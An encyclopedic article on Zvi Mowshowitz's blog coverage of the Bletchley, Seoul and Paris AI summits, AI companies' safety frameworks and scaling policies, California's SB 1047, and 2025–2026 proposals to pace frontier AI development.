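# Don't Worry About the Vase on the International AI Summits and the EU AI Act

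## The blog and the Bletchley Park summit of 2023

*Don't Worry About the Vase* is a blog, now mostly about artificial intelligence, by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz first became known as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering and entered its Hall of Fame in 2007. He has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, run a medical research company and founded Balsa Research, a policy think tank. In his welcome post for new subscribers, *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, he writes that the blog began with thinking and rationality, then moved to Covid and later to AI. Asked for a job title on *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, he offered "rogue journalist about AI".

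Mowshowitz publishes about five posts a week on *Don't Worry About the Vase*. One is a long numbered roundup of the week's AI news, which opens with what the models are useful for, moves on to everyday harms and also covers the largest dangers. Much of it is quotation, interspersed with his comments, which are often only a line or two. Events that need more space get their own posts. In one week of April 2026, he published both "AI #165" and a three-part series on one new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. He warns readers that he cannot check every fact at this speed.

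Mowshowitz judges AI policy mainly by what it does about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He distinguishes this from catastrophic risk, which covers very large harms, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. He thinks the most likely way to lose control in the near term is that people will hand decisions to AI systems wherever doing so benefits them, and anyone who declines will risk falling behind. In his view, nobody yet has a plan to prevent this. He is optimistic about AI's everyday uses and expects even modest efforts to spread them to improve lives and reduce inequality.

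The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. They bring together governments, AI companies and researchers, and produce declarations and voluntary public commitments. The Bletchley summit was about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Mowshowitz reviewed it that month in "On the UK Summit". He found "a lot of talk relative to the amount of action" but still declared the event a success.

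### What the countries signed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, among them the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) identifies particular safety risks in frontier models, which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The signatories named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of these risks. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

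Mowshowitz judged the text paragraph by paragraph against what diplomacy could plausibly deliver. He called the opening passages on opportunity, fairness and privacy "fine and highly unobjectionable". He wanted a stronger word than "catastrophic" but reluctantly accepted it. He found the passage on developers' responsibilities generic, but in the right direction. He wrote that he would have been thrilled if someone had told him six months earlier that governments would get this far.

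The missing word matters in practice because a government worried about losing control has to ask whether a model is safe to train at all, while one worried about an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered virus can concentrate on who gets access to the model. Mowshowitz pressed the question of whether training is safe a month later, when he reviewed the companies' policies.

Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, had signed a more strongly worded joint statement that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold and to set red lines that would trigger immediate shutdown if crossed. They also asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Mowshowitz called this "the real thing", but said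 he did not know how much the Chinese signatories' prominence mattered.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had named existential risk as a priority before the summit but left it out of his closing speech. Mowshowitz presumed that Sunak was protecting the consensus but still found the omission "deeply disappointing". When a reporter reminded Sunak that he had advised people not to lose sleep over the risk, Sunak answered that experts disagree about it and that governments should act despite the uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed that governments should act, but could not see why disagreement among experts should reassure anyone.

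Mowshowitz read the declaration as setting up two regimes. Each country would go its own way on ordinary AI, with a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and risk categories suited to its national circumstances, while on frontier AI the signatories resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and to bring in further countries. He considered this very good progress. The wording only partly supports his reading. The sentences on national discretion concern AI in general, and even in the agenda for frontier risk the signatories recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A country could therefore regulate frontier models lightly, or not at all, without breaking any promise it made at Bletchley.

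China's signature mattered more to Mowshowitz than any other. He observed that everyone who had released an important model had signed except Russia and perhaps North Korea, which would be far easier to bring in later if China was fully on board. He also claimed, without giving evidence of his own in the post, that China's safety policies were ahead of the West's even though its models were well behind. He was replying to Kanjun Qiu, an AI founder who attended the summit and reported that China had already put many of its guardrails into practice. Qiu also met people who argued for pressing on because "opponents won't stop". Mowshowitz replied that whoever argues this way is the opponent who won't stop, and he wondered whether they had tried offering to stop if others did. He made the same case in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*,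 where he said that one of the biggest barriers is "people assuming they can't coordinate and therefore not trying".

One commenter on the post thought the format was a step backwards. The commenter argued that the United Nations already includes every country, so a Security Council resolution would do more than a new coalition without Russia and North Korea.

### The institute, the report and the next summits

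A week before the summit, Sunak announced that Britain would found the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press notice of 27 October 2023, describes the institute's job as examining and testing new types of AI to establish what each model can do. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, who called it a start-up inside government. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher full time. Eighteen weeks in, the taskforce counted 150 years of collective research experience. That figure measures only hiring, which was the hardest part by Hogarth's account, since the government could not match the companies' pay.

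At the summit the leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The United States announced a sister institute. Mowshowitz thought Hogarth was building a very strong team, but reserved judgement on whether it would show enough tangible progress to keep its political support and then use that support on things that matter.

The participants themselves discussed the limits of testing. Qiu reported researchers' complaints that evaluations are static, cover many risks poorly and do not extend to unusual cases in real use. Mowshowitz agreed that evaluations are a key part of any realistic strategy but are not enough on their own. He was more troubled that almost nobody at the summit had talked about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because he saw no plausible future in which AI kept improving without agents becoming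 ubiquitous. The campaign group PauseAI welcomed testing before release but also wanted rules that apply before training.

The hosts also commissioned a "State of the Science" report on AI risk, due before the next summit. Mowshowitz remarked that a government commissioning a report is the opposite of news, but he made an exception for this one because its chair was Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who speaks openly about existential risk.

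He called the summit a success because it came with the promise of two more, in South Korea and France. A declaration without enforcement changes little by itself, but regular meetings give governments a fixed occasion to ask for more, and Qiu credited the plan with starting a dialogue between governments that had not existed before. The judgment also depended on what later hosts would do with the format, and the Paris summit went in another direction.

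### The 42 practices and the companies' answers

Mowshowitz thought the summit's strong substance was in the published company policies. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked the leading AI companies in September to set out how they keep their models safe. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published answers on 27 October, and Inflection followed. Also on 27 October, the government released 42 recommended practices in nine categories, from the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief needs to run it) to the labelling of AI-generated material. It said the practices were a point of reference and not policy it would enforce.

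The most demanding category was "responsible capability scaling". A company would state in advance which dangers it monitors and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. A published policy of this kind is a safety framework, which some companies call a responsible scaling policy. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, defines such a policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) as one that specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. METR expected these policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe but thought that voluntary policies would not be enough to contain it.

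Fifteen researchers scored the six main answers against the 42 practices. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, explains that a company received two points for each practice it met, one for a maybe and none for a failure, out of a possible 84. Mowshowitz reproduced a set of scores in both of his posts and introduced them in the later one as the UK's own grading, but they almost certainly came from this independent panel.

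Mowshowitz wrote that "reality does not grade on a curve," but he accepted the panel's ranking except for OpenAI, which the panel placed fourth and he thought clearly had the second-best policies. The panel's method helps explain the difference. It weighted all 42 practices equally, so a company without a plan for pausing could make up the points elsewhere. Every company met the practice of conducting safety research, which the panel itself took as a sign of loose drafting. Microsoft finished one point ahead of OpenAI even though its answer on capability scaling simply referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

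Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects smarter-than-human AI to be lethal by default, also ranked OpenAI second. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares judged most of the government's requests fine but every company's policy inadequate, and he would have given every policy an F. His colleague Matthew Gray read the companies' answers more closely and rated OpenAI equal to Anthropic. Gray also thought such documents offered little to grade unless a company said something foolish, and that track records would be more informative.

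Mowshowitz's promised follow-up, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), appeared on 5 December. The table sets its verdicts beside the two rankings.

| Company | Score from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Soares's rank | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | A strong first step, vague about when training must stop |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2 | Good principles and a cautious record, no commitments |
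| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3 | Better than nothing, concerned only with misuse |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 | Leaves the matter to OpenAI |
| Amazon | 58% | 5 | Generic corporate language |
| Meta | 48% | 6 | Will not promise to withhold the weights of a dangerous model |
| Inflection | none | none | No content |

Most of the follow-up concerns Anthropic, the only company that had a finished scaling policy. Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and must have a level's safeguards in place before it trains or releases a model that reaches that level. It tests its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computation used in training. One set of tests covers the skills a model would need to copy itself and survive without human help. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks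 triggers a warning. Anthropic pauses training if the next level's safeguards are not ready by then.

Mowshowitz admired several parts of this, above all the promise to run the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. His main objection was that the pause depends on security measures, which Anthropic could install whenever it liked, so no finding about the model itself would be enough to stop training. Level 4, where he would begin to fear the act of training, was not yet defined, and he called the promise to define it later an IOU. The testing interval relied on abilities growing smoothly between checks. He also wanted a number where Anthropic wrote that a model was "unlikely" to survive in the wild. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic had consulted on the tests, was more satisfied and put the chance that the level 3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible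 catastrophe at well over 90%.

They agreed that the larger disagreement was about how company policies would affect regulation. Even flawed policies help if they make good regulation easier by showing what it could look like, but they may do harm if governments accept them as a substitute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the summit that the policies were a prototype for regulation, and Mowshowitz called that statement a huge step in the right direction. Akash, a critic on the forum LessWrong, worried that a weak policy could use up a limited supply of political will. Mowshowitz thought the danger was real, because Anthropic had coupled its policy with statements that painted advocates of a pause as unreasonable. In November he had called the publication of the policies an excellent development, but by December he concluded that it was "ultimately all cheap talk" until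 the companies delivered what they had promised.

The British request started a wider practice of publishing safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including Meta and Amazon, after a further round of promises at Seoul. By then METR could also cite guidance from the EU's code of practice and a California statute, which gives Amodei's idea of a prototype some support. The quality of the policies is less encouraging. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found the gap between companies widening, with a few adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards, and concluded that voluntary pledges are inadequate.

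### Verdicts on the summit

Hogarth, the head of the taskforce, said it had achieved all four of its goals: a consensus on risk, access to models for testing, partner governments and a next summit. Mowshowitz called these modest wins, "but they are wins indeed", and added that Hogarth could hardly have said anything else. Lennart Heim, a researcher who had proposed aims for the summit three months earlier, judged that it had met them. Mowshowitz was less impressed because Britain had produced almost no policy of its own, and American and British cooperation was the easiest kind to get. He had no doubt that awareness had risen, but he thought "raising awareness" was often a euphemism for doing nothing. He also thought national security officials, whose support any serious measure would need, still worried only about misuse by foreign adversaries.

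Others thought the summit achieved too little, for different reasons. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some wanted more specific commitments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus joined trade unions and others in signing a letter that called the summit a lost opportunity "dominated by big tech". Mowshowitz said little about the letter, but his observation that the existing policies had come from the companies that make AI gives it some support.

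Mowshowitz had less patience with the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harms AI already causes. An early keynote speaker had called this a false debate, and Mowshowitz agreed emphatically, since measures such as hardening infrastructure help against both. He was also sceptical of some of the evidence for present harm. Qiu relayed studies in which models suggested a career as a diplomat to affluent users 90% of the time and as a historian to poor users 75% of the time. Mowshowitz asked whether this was bias or sound advice, given how much wealth helps a diplomat. People who study discrimination would answer that such advice helps keep diplomacy a career for the wealthy, a point he did not address.

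The campaign group Control AI criticized the summit from the opposite side, because neither the declaration nor Sunak's closing speech mentioned extinction. In the MIRI assessment, Soares asked for much more than a mention: limits on computing power, an indefinite halt to better chips, independent actuaries to estimate each company's risk, and a plan for when a leading laboratory says it cannot safely continue and smaller groups are close behind. Mowshowitz called Soares "the world's toughest crowd" and conceded that the British requests were obviously not enough. The two differ less about the danger than about how to judge a first attempt. Soares compared it with what safety would require, while Mowshowitz compared it with what governments had been willing to say six months before.

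That standard leaves his verdict open to revision, as he acknowledged. He wrote that a civilian watching from a distance has trouble telling empty talk from real progress at such events. He would not be surprised if, in five years, people looked back on Bletchley as either a turning point or a day when nothing important happened.

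## The Seoul summit of 2024 and the companies' safety promises

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, counted representatives of 20 governments, the European Commission, the United Nations and several of the largest AI companies. Mowshowitz covered it a month late, in a section of his weekly roundup *AI #70* (2024) called "You've Got Seoul". His summary was "Mostly: Diplomacy happened". He thought this made progress hard to judge, because diplomats spend most of their time on groundwork and no part of a deal is settled until the whole deal is. The companies' written promises impressed him more, and he called them "an excellent start", though with a question mark.

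### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments gave the companies a common text for the kind of policy that Britain had asked some of them to publish before Bletchley. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out what the companies undertook to do:

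1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further protection, explain how they chose them, and give examples.
3. Describe the measures that will keep risks below those thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights.
4. Continue with a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no measure can achieve that, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
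5. Report publicly on all of this, except where publication would add to the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their own governments.

The fourth promise is the most important, since few of the companies had said in 2023 that they would ever refuse to build something. But each company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain why in public.

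Mowshowitz pasted in a list of 15 signatories and remarked that, some Chinese companies aside, it was close to "everyone who is anyone". His list omits Google, but the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names 16 companies, including "Google / Google DeepMind", and quotes a DeepMind executive praising the agreement. Google's inclusion strengthens his point. The signatories also included Zhipu.ai from China, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral and Meta, which release their models' weights openly. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

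### The comparison with SB 1047

Mowshowitz found the Seoul text "remarkably similar" to SB 1047, a bill then before California's legislature on the safety of the largest AI models. Under both, a developer has to write down its safety procedures, which means disclosing at least roughly what it is training, and check that its protections work. He overstated the companies' promise when he added that they had agreed to comply with international standards that nobody had yet defined. They agreed only to "take into account" emerging standards and best practice.

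He thought the commitments lacked only two substantial parts of the bill, a shutdown protocol and protection of the weights until the developer chooses to release them. He was right about the shutdown protocol but wrong about the weights. The passage he had just quoted promises "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", and the preamble adds safeguards against insiders. The companies did not say how strong that security had to be.

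Mowshowitz also disliked letting the companies set their own thresholds, which he thought was "worse for everyone", the companies included. A developer that meets a government standard has a defence when something goes wrong. Without such a standard, a company can follow its own policy to the letter and still be told afterwards that its threshold was unreasonable. The public also has to trust a limit chosen by the firm that profits from staying under it. Markus Anderljung, a governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, was less worried. He expected governments and academics to help set thresholds later, and thought publishing the thresholds would let outsiders spot bad ones in the meantime. Most of the signatories had no framework, so he saw getting frameworks in place as the first step.

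### Opposing a law after making the promise

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, welcomed the commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation. Two weeks later he wrote that it was "revealing" how many people opposed laws that would require companies to keep some of these promises. Mowshowitz made a stronger charge in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025), writing that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, all of which had signed at Seoul, had fought every relevant regulation in public and in private. He gave no evidence beyond his own word for the private opposition.

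The best reply appears elsewhere in *AI #70*, in a statement by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind that Mowshowitz reprinted in full because he thought it made the case for restraint well. Krier thinks governments should first observe, then help to form standards, and only then write laws where they are needed. He argues that legislating first would fix in law the details of tests and protections that are still changing, which governments tend to do badly. He would rather have 50 organisations developing evaluations and five advocating regulation than the reverse, which is how he saw the field. If very powerful AI were close, he had no doubt that governments would take it seriously. On this view, a company can sincerely make a promise while opposing a law with the same content, because it can revise the promise when better tests arrive.

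Mowshowitz accepted much of this, including the danger that a bad rule could become permanent. But he answered that SB 1047 and President Biden's executive order on AI were mainly about transparency and monitoring, which is where Krier wanted to start. He suspected that many opponents, unlike Krier, didn't want governments to monitor AI because they might then act. He also dismissed the policy writer Dean Ball's argument against the new regulatory agency in SB 1047, because the same argument would count against nearly any agency.

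His answer works for only part of the bill. SB 1047 would also have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, which goes beyond monitoring and depends on the immature tests that worried Krier. A law that only requires a company to publish a framework and follow it does not have this problem. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, which places roughly that requirement on large developers. Yoshua Bengio had said on the day of the Seoul announcement that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the promises.

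### The scientific report and the ministers' statement

An interim version of the scientific report that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley was ready for the Seoul summit. Mowshowitz skimmed it and was disappointed. He estimated that over 95% of it dealt with familiar concerns such as jobs, deepfakes and privacy. The section on loss of control said that experts disagree, and that losing control of highly capable systems was "not necessarily catastrophic". He found the word "extinction" once. He thought the report in effect used uncertainty as a reason to concentrate on other things, an inference he had also objected to when Rishi Sunak made it after Bletchley.

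A report meant to win the agreement of many governments has to record disagreement among experts where it exists, so the hedging is weak evidence of what its writers believed. The governments at Seoul "unanimously welcomed" the report, according to Imane Bello, who called the summit a success partly for that reason. By contrast, the researcher Jan Brauner described the summit's other main document, the ministers' statement, as "super explicit about existential risk" in a list of outcomes that Mowshowitz reprinted without disputing. Brauner also listed a British grant programme worth about $11 million and cooperation between the AI safety institutes.

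The full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to score the 2023 policies, said the first edition had "no place" in the programme of the Paris summit. Participants discussed it in a small hotel room away from the venue.

Mowshowitz was no happier with China's part. He quoted analysts who found a Chinese statement bland and noted that diplomats responsible for North America had led the delegation, a sign that China saw the matter as part of its relations with the United States. Their remarks seem to concern separate talks between the two governments, so they are of little use for judging China's part in Seoul.

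### A stricter proposal

Eva Behrens and colleagues at the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a think tank, wanted the summit to go much further. They asked governments to treat any advanced model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more as high-risk. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. The group also wanted to forbid open release of such models and to ban "long-term planning agents" until someone proved them safe.

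Mowshowitz, who is not against regulation, thought this was badly designed. SB 1047's threshold started ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and the bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the effective threshold would rise as computing became cheaper. The ICFG wanted its threshold to fall over time. A rising threshold suits a law aimed at the few companies at the frontier. If the law is meant to cover all models above a fixed level of ability, the threshold has to fall, because developers need less computation to reach that level as their methods improve, but the law then soon covers a great many developers. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP, but it imposes duties above that figure and does not ban open release.

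He thought the ban on planning agents seemed to rest on a misunderstanding. He did not know how anyone could allow short-term planning agents while preventing people from turning them into long-term ones. An agent that can choose its next step can be run again after that step, and the ICFG's summary included no test for where the short term ends.

### The frameworks arrive

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Mowshowitz despaired of that summit but thought the frameworks would likely be the concrete legacy of the series. By then every major Western laboratory had published one, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had not.

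Microsoft, which had left the matter to OpenAI in 2023, surprised Mowshowitz most. Its framework applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure in SB 1047, and to models that Microsoft expects to have frontier abilities. The company tests these models throughout training. It will not deploy a model that can do several days' worth of general human work unaided, or nearly all coding at expert level, until it has adequate protections. Mowshowitz called that "a pretty damn good definition" of dangerous autonomy. He was less pleased with the governance section, which he summed up as executives being in charge, and he saw nothing that would in practice stop them from evading their own policy.

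Mowshowitz thought Amazon's framework was strong on security but otherwise a reduced version of Google's. Amazon's document lists the full automation of AI research as a danger because it might speed up work on weapons or hacking tools. He thought this missed the larger danger, that a system able to do all AI research could keep improving itself. He considered Google's revised framework an incremental improvement.

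The xAI document had "DRAFT" on every page. He applauded it for naming five benchmarks the company would use, but it did not give the scores that would trigger action, and he worried that the tests were too easy. He liked that it admitted the plans for loss of control were unfinished. He thought Meta's framework "reeks with disdain for the whole process", like a child's forced apology, and that an online tracker grading the companies on their Seoul promises was far too generous to Meta.

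These are one reader's judgments of documents, and they don't cover how companies behave under pressure. Even at the end of 2025, METR counted fewer companies with such policies published than had signed on the first day in Seoul.

### When voluntary promises can work

In the same post Mowshowitz gave four conditions under which it makes sense to rely on voluntary commitments, and he thought all four were necessary:

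- There are few enough companies to hold each of them responsible.
- They are willing to cooperate.
- Outsiders can see what they are doing.
- Governments can and would step in before it is too late if a company breaks its word.

In February 2025 he thought the first condition roughly held, but that Meta failed the second, if it still counted as a frontier company. The loss of Biden's order and SB 1047 had weakened the third, and he had "less than no faith" in the new American administration.

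Mowshowitz was responding to the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had listed reasons for pessimism about such promises. One was that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mowshowitz objected, "no, this is a Stag Hunt", and did not elaborate. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. The table gives illustrative payoffs to one company.

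| This company | Its rival | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise | 3 | 3 |
| Breaks its promise | Keeps its promise | 2 | 4 |
| Breaks its promise | Breaks its promise | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps its promise | Breaks its promise | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the second row, but that difference changes what a government should do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps its promise. Keeping the promise is worth 3*p* in either game. In the stag hunt, breaking it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so a company should keep its promise whenever *p* is above one half. Published frameworks and outside inspectors can be enough, because they give each company reason to trust the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the promise is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always 1 more than keeping it. A penalty larger than 1 for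 breaking the promise would make keeping it the better choice, whereas more trust would not.

A stag hunt is still fragile when many have to take part. If one defector is enough to spoil it, and each of a signatory's 15 rivals is independently 95% likely to keep its word, there is only a 46% chance that all of them will. Mowshowitz described something like this after DeepSeek released its impressive models in the winter of 2024–25. He wrote that people saw one party defecting and concluded that cooperation was over.

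Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If a reckless winner would probably lose control of its system and die with everyone else, winning alone is worth less than shared caution, and Mowshowitz is right. But an executive who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous does face the dilemma Wildeford described.

### The pacing statements of 2026

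In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and made the same promise in a reply quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). If evaluators really get that access, the promises would partly meet Mowshowitz's third condition. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while in the lead.

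In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, addressed the weakness that Mowshowitz had seen at Seoul, where every company picked its own threshold. He proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until researchers had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noticed that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their score per piece, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to any limit than they are.

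Mowshowitz raised the same problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), adding that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training and so misses "at least half the picture". He still thanked OpenAI for publishing its figures despite some disadvantage to itself. He called on Anthropic, Google and the other labs to publish theirs, since the scores show how fast each company is progressing even if outsiders cannot compare them between companies.

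On 30 November both companies went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, and the principles he quotes do leave every number unspecified.

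In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves AI, and govern the pace of the frontier. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had occurred, but the company wanted better security and alignment than it had. The delay is close to the signatories' promise at Seoul to hold back a model until the protections are ready, though Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide when it has met it.

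Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relayed that Reuters had compared this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier likened Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the slower speed to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted a pause in AI research and an attempt at an international deal. Amodei rejects a pause as "both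 infeasible and undesirable".

Mowshowitz responded two days later in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will draw its rivals into a "Race to the Top" on safety. Mowshowitz answered that it also draws them into a race to superintelligence, and that the safety gains do not justify that race if Anthropic's own standard is "still woefully inadequate", as he believes it is. He agreed with Amodei that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws on frontier AI than Congress does. But he wrote that liability alone could not be enough, because the incentives are misaligned.

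He was warmer about OpenAI's statement, which he called "excellent" in *AI #197* (2026), but he was praising its refusal to hand the future over to AI. He did not think the refusal was enough. He wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," since there will be strong pressure to let superintelligence decide things once it exists.

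## The Paris AI Action Summit of 2025

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was called the AI Action Summit, a change from the name of Britain's meeting, the AI Safety Summit. Mowshowitz titled his post *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He first tried to write that the series could still recover, but he no longer believed it by the time he published. He thought the earlier summits had been perhaps the best hope for international coordination on AI safety, and that in Paris governments had coordinated against safety.

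France had broader aims than Britain. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The summit's size made agreement harder but helped France attract investors. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, opened it by talking about sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had in effect cut discussion of risk from the programme. Other groups hastily arranged sessions in hotels around the city on security threats and the companies' safety frameworks. He found that AI's current harms also got little attention.

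### What the statement left out

The summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, while CSIS counted 61. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, were also missing.

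The signatories wanted to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration and make AI sustainable. They launched a platform for AI in the public interest, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on jobs.

Mowshowitz called the text "Actively worse than nothing" and a betrayal of the first two summits. He complained that it contained nothing about safeguards, transparency, frameworks, catastrophic risks "or even previous commitments".

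Mowshowitz was wrong about transparency and previous commitments. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to continue their work on transparency. The words "safe" and "safety" occur six times, although two are in the stock phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and one is in the name of the Bletchley summit. Late editing does not explain his mistake, because the paragraph on the earlier summits was already in the 30 January draft he was discussing, which Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full, and in the copy that the Council of the European Union (2025) sent to delegations on 7 February.

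Mowshowitz was right that the Paris statement neglected catastrophic risk. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or losing control of AI, and the only danger its safety paragraph singles out is to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. His best evidence is that the governments dropped a promise they had made at Seoul. They had agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without protection, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and sets no new deadline. That left companies to set their own limits, which Mowshowitz had already criticized as a weakness of the Seoul summit.

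Mowshowitz did not really argue that the statement was worse than none. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute came closer to giving a reason in a Taipei Times opinion piece (2025), where he called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". A vague new text can replace a more precise one as the starting point for the next negotiation. But the signatories praised Bletchley and withdrew nothing they had agreed there, so any harm depended on whether later hosts followed the French example.

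### Why Britain and America refused

A British government spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Mowshowitz thought this was the right reason to refuse to sign. But the prime minister's spokesman also said that Britain "agreed with much of the leaders' declaration", according to a Times article reposted on Storyfa. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected a simpler motive and joked that Britain's only coherent policy was to avoid annoying the Americans. The official reason also falls short of Mowshowitz's, since a government that wants more about national security may have cyberattacks in mind and not human extinction. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had at least said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

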